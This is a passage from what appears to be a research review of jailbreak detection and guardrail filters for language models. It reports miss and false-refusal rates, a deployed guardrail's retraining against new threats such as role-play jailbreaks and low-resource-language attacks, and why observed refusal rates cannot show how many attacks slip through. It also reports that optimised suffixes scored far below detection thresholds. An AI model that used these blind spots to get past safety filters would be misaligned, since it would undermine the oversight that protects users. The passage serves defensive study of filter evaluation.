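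Piet and colleagues also developed a method to find such attacks without human labels. It separates the jailbreak text from the harmful request, attaches that text to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false-refusal rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for weekly retraining. However, it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed.

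The timing in this replay is partly artificial. For one of its two jailbreak sources, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew each day's attacks in proportion to the votes. They also assume that attackers do not know about the detector, so the jailbreaks in the replay change over time but not in response to it.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed guardrail model sold by the security company Sangfor, which employs some of them. Between April and June 2026, they identified 15 kinds of threat that the guardrail needed to learn. Sources included customers, Sangfor's security team and an automatic search for groups of at least 30 conversations unlike the training data. An automated retraining system fixed all but one of the 15, an attack in a language with little training data.

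They built test sets for six of the threats, mainly from production traffic. Two of the results show opposite errors:

| Threat | Attacks missed, first version | Benign prompts refused, first version | Attacks missed, after retraining | Benign prompts refused, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 57.4% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 2.6% | 66.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

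The first version missed few role-play attacks because it refused most role-play, harmless or not.

These are rare first-hand figures on what a deployed filter missed, but they cover only threats that someone noticed, so the overall missed-attack rate is unknown. Retraining took 16 to 24 hours per threat, including the time to confirm the threat but not the time before anyone discovered it, when attackers could already have been using it.

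### What a refusal rate leaves open

Suppose a share $h$ of traffic consists of attacks, the system misses a share $R$ of them, and it refuses a share $F$ of benign prompts. The share of all traffic that it refuses is then

$$f=h(1-R)+(1-h)F.$$

The developer observes $f$ but none of the three quantities on the right. Anthropic's 0.05% would fit a perfect filter if attacks made up 0.05% of traffic, or a filter that misses 95% of attacks if they made up 1% of traffic and there were no false refusals. As long as attacks are rare, the figure limits $F$ to at most about 0.05%, but it puts no useful limit on $R$. A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous, since attackers may have given up or found an attack that works.

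Reviewers can narrow this down by labelling a random sample of answered chats, but the sample has to be very large. If they find no attacks in 10,000 chats, the 95% upper limit on missed attacks is 0.03% of answered chats. If correctly refused attacks make up 0.07% of traffic, the missed-attack rate could still be as high as $0.03/(0.03+0.07)=30\%$. Lowering the 30% limit to 1% would take about 424,000 chats without a missed attack, and reviewers would have to recognise every attack they read.

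Reviewers could save time by sampling more heavily from chats that score just below the threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling. This helps only if missed attacks tend to score there, but most of the optimised suffixes in Leong's test scored about 0.01.
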